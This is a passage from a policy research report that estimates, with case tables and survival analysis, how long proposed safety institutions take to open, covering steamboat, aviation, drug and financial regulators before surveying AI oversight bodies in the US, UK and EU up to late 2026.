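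Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues found no sign across 85 countries that worse natural disasters bring more reform (*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, 2021). They compared disasters in 2007–2011 with changes in each government's policies for reducing disaster risk by 2011–2015, using governments' scores of their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. Neither the number of disasters nor the deaths, economic losses or people affected predicted improvement, and the correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan reported none.

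Self-assessment is a crude measure, and this one missed that Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one in September 2012, 18 months after the Fukushima disaster. The study is good evidence against a general link between the size of a disaster and the reform of disaster policy, but weaker evidence about whether a particular disaster can lead to the creation of a particular body.

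### The disasters that nobody counts

It is hard to show that disasters cause safety institutions to be created. Large accidents are common enough that almost any law will have followed one, and a historian who starts from the law will find it. Accidents that led to nothing are easily forgotten, as are failed proposals. To measure the effect of disasters, one would also have to count those that produced no institution, and compare both groups with periods without a major disaster.

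Many disasters have not led to new safety institutions. The Target and Equifax breaches produced no cyber board, and the panic of 1907 did not lead to federal deposit insurance. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but led to very little international governance. COVID-19 killed over seven million people by official counts, yet governments set up few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

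Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. The response to Chernobyl supports this. Within five months, governments agreed two conventions, on warning other countries of an accident and on helping them, and the IAEA already existed to draft them. But the conclusion is too strong for domestic bodies, since the FDIC and CERT were both new institutions created after crises. A national government can fund a new institution itself, while an international one needs every important member to agree to join. The campaigner Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, similarly argues against waiting for a small AI disaster to bring regulation.

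Triggers can still have an effect despite this objection. The collisions of 1958 brought forward an aviation bill already planned for the next year, and the sulfanilamide deaths led politicians to add a safety review to a drug bill that had lacked one. In both cases, records show what politicians intended before the disaster. Few other cases have such records, so the most reliable check is to look at an industry where every accident is recorded, including those that led to no change.

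### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats come close to this. High-pressure boilers let them carry people and freight cheaply up the Mississippi and its tributaries, but the boilers sometimes exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the explosions and deaths on these rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860. Their rates imply at least two explosions in each of those years. No matter when Congress passed a steamboat law in that period, someone could have named a recent explosion as the cause.

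Congress let several deadly steamboat explosions go by without passing a safety law. When the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a member introduced a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill soon failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst, in what was probably the first federal research grant. A bill for federally funded inspections also failed in 1832.

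The Senate passed another bill in early 1838 with President Van Buren's support. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House then acted. The law passed in July, less than three months after the explosion, because the bill was already halfway through Congress.

The law was weak. The U.S. Congress required federal judges to appoint inspectors who had no financial interest in making engines, but it set no standard for the inspections. Boat owners paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspectors' only income from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Inspectors did not have to test boilers under pressure, and looking at a boiler revealed little about whether it would burst. The law did make an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

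People began complaining about the law almost at once, but replacing it took another 14 years. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. This is hard to reconcile with estimates by Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger figure probably includes other waters and perhaps other kinds of accident. On 28 July the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed the new law 33 days later.

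Steamboats had become much safer by 1852, when explosions per mile travelled were about a tenth of the 1825 rate. But traffic had grown so fast that the number of explosions had risen from four to sixteen, and the public noticed the explosions rather than the rate. Western boat owners also wanted a new system if the government paid for inspections, and they got the rule on negligence removed. Eastern owners tended to oppose the law.

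The 1852 Act created the Steamboat Inspection Service. Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992) describes nine supervising inspectors who, with their local staff, had to test passenger boats' boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They could also order repairs and license pilots and engineers. The service took about 20 years to arrive, counting from the 1832 bill. The inspectors of 1838 were individuals working for fees with no standing organisation, so they do not count as an earlier start of the service.

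Langlois and colleagues tested whether either law worked, allowing for the trend over time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 law, but the 1852 law was associated with about 65% fewer explosions and 83% fewer deaths per mile than their model predicted without it. The benefit shrank as boats improved for other reasons. The explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend implied in 1853, and a little under 60% of it by 1860. Pumps that kept boilers filled while a boat was stopped had spread just before 1852, so they may account for some of the drop attributed to the law.

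The deadliest explosion came in April 1865, when the *Sultana*, badly overloaded with freed Union prisoners, blew up near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. The Civil War was ending and President Lincoln had just been murdered, so the country's attention was elsewhere. Congress didn't put the inspectors under central control until 1871. It had passed a law within three months of the *Moselle* explosion, which killed less than a tenth as many people.

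### What a forecaster can see beforehand

Triggers are hard to predict, but the best sign that a proposal will move quickly after one is a bill that has already been drafted. Congress was considering a bill before five of the triggers in the table: the airship crash, *The Jungle*, the elixir deaths, the thalidomide story and the bank closures that led to the FDIC. All five bills became law within nine months of the trigger. The other 11 cases took from one month to six years, and three of the quickest needed no statute. But a bill is no evidence that a trigger is coming, and Congress ignored deposit insurance bills for 47 years.

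A named sponsor is a less useful sign, because nearly every proposal has one, including those that failed. The sponsor's position matters more. Steagall and Sarbanes chaired the committees that handled their bills, and presidents or departments backed several of the bodies that were created without a crisis. A sponsor can also hurt a proposal, as Aldrich hurt the plan for a central bank.

A host agency mainly shortens the last stage, from law to opening, and does little to shorten the wait for a trigger. The Federal Aviation Agency, the NTSB and CISA inherited staff and opened within six months of their laws, while the CFPB took a year. The exception is the Environmental Protection Agency, which took 2.7 years to begin reviewing new chemicals.

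Industry support is a better guide to the idle period. Powerful businesses opposed food and drug control, deposit insurance, securities regulation and the auditing regulator, and each went more than ten years without a trigger. Support does not guarantee speed, however, as aircraft makers asked for a regulator and still waited years. After a trigger, opponents won concessions more often than long delays. Forecasters who see strong opposition should therefore expect a longer wait and, if the institution is created, weaker powers.

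Knowing whether one party controls both the presidency and Congress helps little in forecasting when a safety body will be created. Divided governments passed the laws creating the Federal Aviation Agency and the PCAOB within eight months of their triggers, while a unified government took three years to create the Air Safety Board. Party control mattered more when the parties disagreed about the body itself. The Democrats created the Federal Reserve and the CFPB only after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress.

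It also matters whether the executive can act without a new law. CERT, the near-miss reporting system and the Cyber Safety Review Board all got their founding decision this way within nine months of a trigger. However, bodies created this way are easier to close. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in a day, and in 2001 the Bush administration ended Project Impact, a federal programme that helped towns prepare for disasters. Birkland thinks ending it was easy partly because Congress had never required it.

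## How to turn the cases into a probability

The sector histories contain 26 lags, ranging from about a month to 48 years, and three proposals that have not yet led to an institution. Together they imply that a newly proposed safety institution has about a 42% chance of opening within five years. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 60%. It also depends heavily on whether a trigger occurs.

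### All the cases in one table

The table lists the cases from the shortest lag to the longest. A plus sign marks a censored case, for which only the minimum wait is known, and an asterisk marks a grant of power to an existing agency. The last column, explained below, gives the estimated share of proposals still waiting after the lag in that row.

| Institution or power | First serious proposal | Trigger | Legal creation | First operation | Lag in years | Still waiting, S(t) |
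|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | November 1988 | November 1988 | December 1988 | December 1988 | 0.1 | 96.6% |
| Committee on Safety of Drugs (UK) | 1962–63 | Late 1961 | June 1963 | January 1964 | About 1 | 93.1% |
| National Transportation Safety Board | March 1966 | None | October 1966 | April 1967 | 1.1 | 89.7% |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Early 1944 | None | April 1947 | Summer 1945 (provisional) | About 1.5 | 82.8% |
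| US proof that drugs work* | April 1961 | July 1962 | October 1962 | October 1962 | 1.5 | 82.8% |
| Federal Aviation Agency | May 1957 | April 1958 | August 1958 | December 1958 | 1.6 | 79.3% |
| HSIB (England) | March 2015 | None | April 2016 | April 2017; replaced October 2023 | 2.0 | 75.9% |
| CISA | June 2016 | None | November 2018 | November 2018 | 2.4 | 72.4% |
| ENISA | February 2003 | None | March 2004 | September 2005 | 2.6 | 69.0% |
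| Air Safety Board | Probably 1935–38 | 1935 | June 1938 | 1938–39; abolished June 1940 | Under 4 (counted as 3) | 65.5% |
| CFPB | Summer 2007 | September 2008 | July 2010 | July 2011 | About 4 | 62.1% |
| National Patient Safety Board (US) | December 2022 | None | Not created | None | 4.0+ | 62.1% |
| US drug safety review* | June 1933 | Autumn 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 | 5.0 | 58.4% |
| US cyber board with subpoena power | November 2021 | None | Not created | None | 5.1+ | 58.4% |
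| Bureau of Cyber Statistics | March 2020 | None | Not created by October 2025 | None | 5.6+ | 58.4% |
| Aeronautics Branch | May 1920 | September 1925 | May 1926 | December 1926 | 6.6 | 54.2% |
| Federal Reserve | November 1907 | October 1907 | December 1913 | November 1914 | 7.0 | 45.9% |
| HFEA (UK) | July 1984 | None | November 1990 | August 1991 | 7.0 | 45.9% |
| European Chemicals Agency | February 2001 | None | December 2006 | June 2008 | 7.3 | 41.7% |
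| Toxic Substances Control Act* | February 1971 | None | October 1976 | July 1979 | 8.4 | 37.6% |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | November 2012 | December 2020 | May 2021 | February 2022; members dismissed January 2025 | 9.2 | 33.4% |
| Chemical Safety Board | By February 1988 | None clear | November 1990 | January 1998 | At least 9.9 | 29.2% |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1966 | December 1974 | August 1975 | April 1976 | About 10 | 25.0% |
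| OPCW | April 1984 | None | April 1997 | June 1997 | 13.1 | 20.9% |
| SEC | 1919 | Early 1933 | June 1934 | October 1934 | About 15 | 16.7% |
| IAEA | March 1946 | August 1953 | July 1957 | 1962 | About 16 | 12.5% |
| PCAOB | June 1978 | December 2001 | July 2002 | 2003 | About 25 | 8.3% |
| US control of food and drugs* | 1879 | February 1906 | June 1906 | January 1907 | About 28 | 4.2% |
| FDIC | January 1886 | March 1933 | June 1933 | January 1934 | 48.0 | 0% |

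The calculations treat approximate lags as exact. They count the wait for the Bureau of Cyber Statistics only up to October 2025, the last date on which the record confirms that it did not exist.

For the 26 completed cases, the median lag is 6.8 years and the middle half runs from 2.0 to 10 years. With the three censored cases included, the median is 7.0 years and the middle half runs from 2.4 to 13.1 years. Leaving them out introduces little bias because there are only three and none has been pending for long.

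### Kaplan–Meier: counting the bodies still missing

Medical researchers often have to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For institutions, the event is the opening of a body, so a proposal "survives" for as long as nobody acts on it. The formula is:

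S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over each time, up to t, at which a body began work

Here n is the number of proposals still waiting just before that time, and d is the number of bodies that opened then.

At 0.1 years, 29 proposals were waiting and one body, CERT, opened, so S is 28/29, or 96.6%. At one year, 28 were waiting and one opened, so S is 96.6% times 27/28, or 93.1%. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

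The censored cases affect the calculation from four years onwards. The proposed patient-safety board has waited 4.0 years, so it counts among the 19 still waiting when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened, and then it drops out. With both removed, 17 are still waiting at five years, when the drug safety review began, and S falls to 62.1% × 16/17, or 58.4%. The two cyber proposals drop out next, leaving 14. Each censored case therefore counts for the years it is known to have waited, without any guess about when its wait will end.

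Most forecasts concern a body that people proposed some time ago. Its chance of opening within the next k years, if it has already waited t years, is:

P = 1 − S(t + k)/S(t)

For a body that has waited four years, the chance of opening in the next three is 1 − 45.9/62.1, or 26%. This counts the Federal Reserve and Britain's fertility regulator, which both opened at 7.0 years. A forecast that stopped a month earlier would exclude them and give 1 − 54.2/62.1, or 13%. The real chance cannot double in a month. The estimate jumps because there are so few cases, which makes any figure close to a jump unreliable.

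*Actuarial Analysis of Survival after Breast Cancer Diagnosis among Lithuanian Females* uses the same conditional formula for patients and gives Greenwood's formula for the margin of error. Applied to the table, Greenwood's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 60% for the 42% chance of opening within five years.

### A constant hazard rate

A simpler method avoids the jumps by assuming that the chance of opening is the same every year. The hazard rate, written λ, is the number of bodies created divided by the total years that all the proposals waited. The 29 proposals waited about 251 years between them, and 26 bodies opened:

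λ = 26/251 = 0.104 a year

The chance of opening within k years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−λk)

This gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.31), or 27%, over three years and 40% over five, both close to the Kaplan–Meier figures. The margin of error for the three-year chance runs from about 19% to 37%.

The assumption of a constant rate is convenient but doubtful. Ten bodies opened within three years of being proposed, a rate of 0.14 a year. The rate was only 0.04 between three and six years, then 0.19 between six and ten, and 0.07 after that. The low rate between three and six years is based on two openings and may be chance. The low rate after ten years is easier to explain, since the proposals that governments find easy to accept are no longer among those still waiting. The average rate also depends on a few very long waits. Deposit insurance alone accounts for 48 of the 251 years of waiting, and without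 it the chance of opening within three years would be 31%.

### How a trigger changes the rate

The constant rate combines years in which little was happening with years just after a disaster. Separating them gives very different rates. Without a trigger, the proposals waited a total of 218.5 years and 10 bodies opened, a rate of 0.046 a year. After a trigger, they waited a total of 32.5 years and 16 bodies opened, a rate of 0.49 a year.

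| Situation | Hazard rate per year | Chance of opening within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Not known whether a trigger has occurred | 0.104 | 27% |
| No trigger | 0.046 | 13% |
| After a trigger | 0.49 | 77% |

Part of this tenfold difference comes from defining a trigger as an event that led to a body. A forecaster who has just watched a disaster doesn't know whether it will lead to one. We can partly correct for this by adding four disasters that didn't: the panic of 1907 for deposit insurance, and the breaches at Target, the federal personnel office and Equifax for a cyber board. Allowing each three years to have an effect, roughly the time it took newspaper coverage to vanish in Kahn's study of environmental disasters, adds about ten years without a new body. The rate after a trigger then falls to 0.38 a year, and the three-year chance to 68%. The true figure is probably lower still,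 because these are only the failures that the sector histories happened to mention.

Triggers are also rare. Twelve occurred during the 218.5 years in which proposals had not yet had one, or about one every 18 years. In the other four cases with a trigger, the trigger came before the proposal. Someone forecasting a body that has had no trigger should therefore not assume that a trigger will come in time.

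Neither rate applies once a law or order has created a body. The median wait from legal creation to first operation was about eight months, and 23 of the 26 opened within two years. The exceptions were the Chemical Safety Board, the IAEA and the review of new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

### The chance that the body survives

A body may open and then close before the forecast date, so the probability that it exists on that date is the chance that it opens times the chance that it then survives. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's abstract gives 62%. The agencies existed for about 6,550 years in total, so roughly 3.8% of those still operating ended each year.

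Agencies vary widely around that average. Those created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation, and roughly twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaked about five years after an agency started. They explain that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait to see how it performs.

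Lewis's figure may be too high for someone who cares only whether the work continues, because he counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had changed, even when its staff carried on elsewhere. But he left out purely advisory bodies, which are probably easier to close. In the table, the Air Safety Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board stopped working within three years of opening. That is 2 of 26, or 8%, compared with the 11% that Lewis's average rate implies.

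International organisations last longer than American agencies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) recorded the fate of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 had died, but only 47 (8% of the 561) had died within ten years of their founding. Lewis's rate would remove about 32% of American agencies in ten years. The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, but she warns against reading this as a life expectancy, because the surviving ones may last for centuries. Averaging only completed lags makes the same error, because it leaves out proposals that have not yet led to an institution.

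For a national body that has waited four years, the chance of opening in the next three was 26%. If it opens halfway through that period, it has a 94% chance, at Lewis's rate, of lasting the remaining year and a half. The chance that it exists on the forecast date is therefore 26% × 94%, or about 25%. Abolition matters more over longer periods. The same body has a 66% chance of opening within ten years, but only about a 55% chance of existing at the end of the ten years.

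### Changing the cases

The choice of start dates and cases affects some results more than others.

| Cases used | Number (censored) | Median lag in years | Opened within five years | Hazard rate per year | Chance of opening within three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 (3) | 7.0 | 42% | 0.10 | 27% |
| Later start dates | 29 (3) | 4.6 | 52% | 0.15 | 36% |
| Without treaty bodies | 26 (3) | 7.0 | 43% | 0.10 | 27% |
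| Only binding powers over companies | 13 (0) | 7.0 | 31% | 0.08 | 21% |
| Without grants to existing agencies | 25 (3) | 7.0 | 40% | 0.11 | 27% |
| With two abandoned proposals added | 31 (5) | 7.0 | 39% | 0.08 | 22% |

The test with later start dates uses a later date from the sector histories for six cases. Deposit insurance starts from the House vote of 1932, the SEC from the January 1934 report, and the IAEA from Eisenhower's speech. The drug safety review starts in November 1937, the European Chemicals Agency in October 2003, and the Cyber Safety Review Board in July 2014. These changes shorten the median lag by more than two years. The shorter lags come mostly from knowing which proposal won, but they are a fairer guide when the body being forecast is already in a bill that has passed one house.

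Removing the three bodies created by treaty barely changes the result, because one was among the fastest cases and two were among the slowest. Their lags of about 1.5, 13.1 and 16 years are too few and too scattered to support a separate estimate. Progress on new technologies may be slow because, according to Cihon and colleagues, negotiations are hard when a few states have much more at stake, or know much more, than the others. A forecaster who thinks this applies should use a rate below 0.10, but the table doesn't show how far below.

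Whether an institution has binding powers matters more. Of the 29 cases, 13 are bodies or grants of power that let officials license companies, give them orders or penalise them. This group excludes accident investigators, even those that can demand evidence. Only 31% of the 13 were operating within five years of first being proposed, compared with 50% of the other 16. That fits the expectation that industry fights hardest against powers that can cost it money, though the groups are too small to be sure.

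Even 31% is probably too high, because all 13 cases are regulators that were eventually created. Some serious proposals very likely never produced a regulator, and the sample leaves them out.

### Missing failures and other limits

The table over-represents famous institutions and probably omits many failed proposals. The sector histories mention two of these, the Information Security Foundation, proposed in 1991, and compulsory national reporting of serious harm in hospitals, proposed in 1999. Adding them as censored cases of about 35 and 27 years leaves the median at 7.0 years but reduces the chance of arrival within three years from 27% to 22%.

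The number of forgotten proposals is unknown. If there were ten, each still unfulfilled after decades, the median wait would rise to 9.9 years and the chance of a body opening within five years would fall from 42% to 31%. If failures outnumbered successes, the median might not exist, because most proposals would never lead to a body.

Research on agency closures had a similar problem. According to Lewis, a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed, which made agencies look almost permanent. But Kaufman's data left out agencies that were created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis included short-lived agencies and found that most of those created since 1946 had closed.

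Lewis also notes that models of this kind implicitly assume that everything still alive will eventually die. Using a constant hazard rate for proposals means assuming that every proposed institution will eventually open, which may be wrong for the patient-safety board or the statistics bureau.

The margins of error above are also too narrow. Clark and colleagues explain that the Kaplan–Meier method treats events as independent, but many of these events were not. For example, some boards were modelled on the American crash investigator, and American drug regulators received their powers in three successive grants. The 26 completed cases therefore contain less information than 26 unrelated ones would.

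Twenty-one of the 29 cases are American, and several date from a time when federal regulation of any product was unusual. British ministers can often act without a statute, so the rates may be too low for a British advisory body. They may be too high for a country with less money or fewer experts. A reasonable forecaster would start with the rate that fits the body's powers and stage, adjust it for known support or opposition, and avoid giving the answer to the nearest percentage point.

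### Earlier attempts to measure governance lag

Other researchers have tried to measure how far governments fall behind technology, but most of them time something other than the creation of an institution. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) separates the delays in noticing the effects of AI-controlled robots, responding to them and helping the people affected. It proposes ways to measure these delays but reports no measurements. Liu treats a lag as ending with a new enforceable duty or a funded programme, not with public statements or preliminary consultations, and this rule is also useful for dating institutions.

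*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives delays of 435 to 664 days for three American legislative provisions that touch on AI, including one on training government buyers. These provisions are small additions to the work of existing agencies, so their delays are a poor guide to how long a new regulator would take.

The most ambitious attempt is a working paper from Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposes a Governance Lag Index built from four dates: when someone documents a failure, when a voluntary framework addresses it, when a law covers it and when officials can enforce that law. The formula is:

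index = (framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

The two middle dates cancel, so the index is the time from documentation to enforcement. The middle dates can still show where the delay occurred.

That interval starts with a known failure instead of a proposed institution, and it can end quickly if a regulator already exists. Wedd gives aviation a lag of about 4.5 months, from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the worldwide grounding in March 2019. The FAA was by then 60 years old. The lag shows how fast established regulators can act, and using it to estimate how long it takes to create one would be a serious mistake.

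Wedd's historical figures also need checking before anyone uses them. The formula starts the lag at documentation, which the table dates to reports published in 2019 for the aviation case, but the aviation lag is counted from the crash. The nuclear lag of about four months ends with a reactor shutdown in July 1979, three months before the report that the table counts as documentation. The financial lag of 82 months runs from the fall of Lehman Brothers to a 2015 rule on banks' trading, but the law behind that rule also created a consumer bureau, which opened after 34 months.

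Wedd concludes that the lag for AI significantly exceeds these precedents, but his figures don't yet show this. He gives lags of 82 months for finance and about seven years for medicine. His example for AI is prompt injection, a way of hijacking an AI system by hiding instructions in the text it reads. By March 2026, it had gone more than 40 months without an enforced remedy, about half as long as the other two lags. That wait had not ended, so it might still turn out longer than either.

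Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* has an extreme form of the completed-cases problem. It reports a median of 5.6 years for documented AI failures, but only 9 of its 90 cases had reached enforcement. The real median isn't necessarily much longer, because some of the other 81 failures had been documented only a year or so earlier. A proper estimate would account for how long each of those 81 had gone without enforcement, though it might not yet be possible to calculate the median.

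The same post says aviation regulators existed before commercial aviation, but the first American regulator came 12 years after the first scheduled airline. It also gives aviation a response time of 12 to 36 months, apparently because that figure measures how long new aircraft types take to be approved, not the response to a crash. A later Failure-First post, covering 133 cases, calls the lag for prompt injection fully computable at 1,421 days, even though enforcement was still pending. It also dates the enforcement of the European Union's first AI prohibitions to February 2026, while the earlier post says they apply from February 2025.

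## AI oversight bodies: when each was proposed and what exists now

By December 2026, Britain and the United States had each opened an institute to test AI models within about a year of announcing it. As in the older cases, these first bodies had no power to compel anyone. The European Union had an office that could penalise the makers of general-purpose models, five years after proposing its AI law. American scholars had been proposing an AI regulator for more than ten years, but Congress had not created one. There was also no international inspectorate.

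### Twelve years of plans for an American regulator

In September 2014, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution. The commission's experts would advise other agencies, courts and legislators about robots and AI, but would not make rules for companies at first.

Matthew Scherer went further in "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems", published in a Harvard law journal in spring 2016. He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) proposed the strongest body of the three, an agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed them to be safe and effective.

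The wait for a regulator is best measured from Scherer's article, because the commission Calo proposed would not have regulated anyone. That makes the wait at least 10.5 years. Counting from Calo's proposal would make it 12.2 years.

These articles had little effect in Congress before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. A company executive's testimony doesn't meet the definition of a serious proposal. That September, the two senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that does meet it, calling for an independent oversight body to license and audit developers. A forecaster who doubts that law journal articles should count as the first proposals can measure from this framework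 instead, which gives a wait of at least 3.2 years.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different plan, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The Department of Energy, rather than a separate agency, would run a programme to test advanced systems, and a developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's main duties for developers,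 which grow with the developer's size and include describing each model publicly, managing catastrophic risks, submitting to independent audits and reporting serious incidents. The listed duties do not include getting the government's permission before releasing a model.

Trahan's November 2026 revision includes an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The department already has a centre that tests AI models, so the office would count as a new institution only if it got its own staff and mandate.

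Other members of Congress had less detailed or more drastic plans. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing AI (*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, so its powers could change a good deal before a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

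Apart from the Sanders–Casar bill, the plans with the most support have become less demanding. Tutt wanted approval before sale and Altman wanted licences, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and audits. As with Eisenhower's atomic agency, a less demanding proposal may make the body easier to create. But an American AI regulator created in the next few years would then probably be much weaker than an "FDA for algorithms".

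### A voluntary system with some force behind it

While Congress was considering these bills, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks to need special attention. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. By its terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

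The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have a gap if a major developer declines to join, that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and that the order provides no new money.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. On 4 August White House officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but they had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

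Conner has a point. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. This report still does not count the scheme as a regulator, because it gives new tasks to existing agencies and no separate body runs it. Outsiders also cannot check what standard a model has to meet, so they could not tell whether the government was applying one.

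On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and he and six firms signed an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord could delay the creation of a regulator, as the American accountants' voluntary scheme did.

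Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, four officials lead it, including the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. All four have other jobs, as the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board did. Its task is to coordinate agencies and deal with companies and the public, so it does not qualify as a safety institution either.

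### Testing institutes

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute about half a year later, on 2 November, and published its first test results in May 2024, a little over a year after the announcement. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on 1 November 2023. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published results from its first test of an unreleased model that November. The earliest published proposal seems to be the announcement, as with the computer emergency team of 1988, so the lag is also about a year.

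Both governments could move quickly because they needed neither a statute nor the power to compel anyone. The companies agreed to hand over their models, and ministers or departments provided the money. If there was a trigger, it was the success of ChatGPT, a popular product, whereas the triggers in the older cases were all disasters, scandals or crises.

The British institute was set up quickly but without statutory powers, so developers can refuse to cooperate with it. Because it depends on their goodwill, it also has a reason to avoid offending them, though it may learn more from willing companies than an inspector would from hostile ones. If AI followed the pattern of British medicine, the institute would get statutory powers between about 2029 and 2032, but three medical cases are weak evidence for that.

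In June 2025, under a new president, the Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. After Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

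According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. Its job also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre is still part of NIST and still tests models, so it has survived by Lewis's measure of agency closure. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a 2023 forecast that the AI Safety Institute would exist in 2026 came true.

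It has taken on more work even under an administration that disliked AI regulation. In May 2026 it reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had by then renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, less than the $14 million it gave the Chemical Safety Board. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought this too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

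A statute would make the centre harder to close, but the bill's figures only limit what Congress may later spend. The Chemical Safety Board's statute did not guarantee it a budget either.

At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill for a voluntary programme at NIST to track flaws in AI systems. The programme is the nearest AI equivalent of the aviation reporting system and would face the same reluctance to report mistakes.

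### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate them. The proposal included no AI Office and few provisions on general-purpose models.

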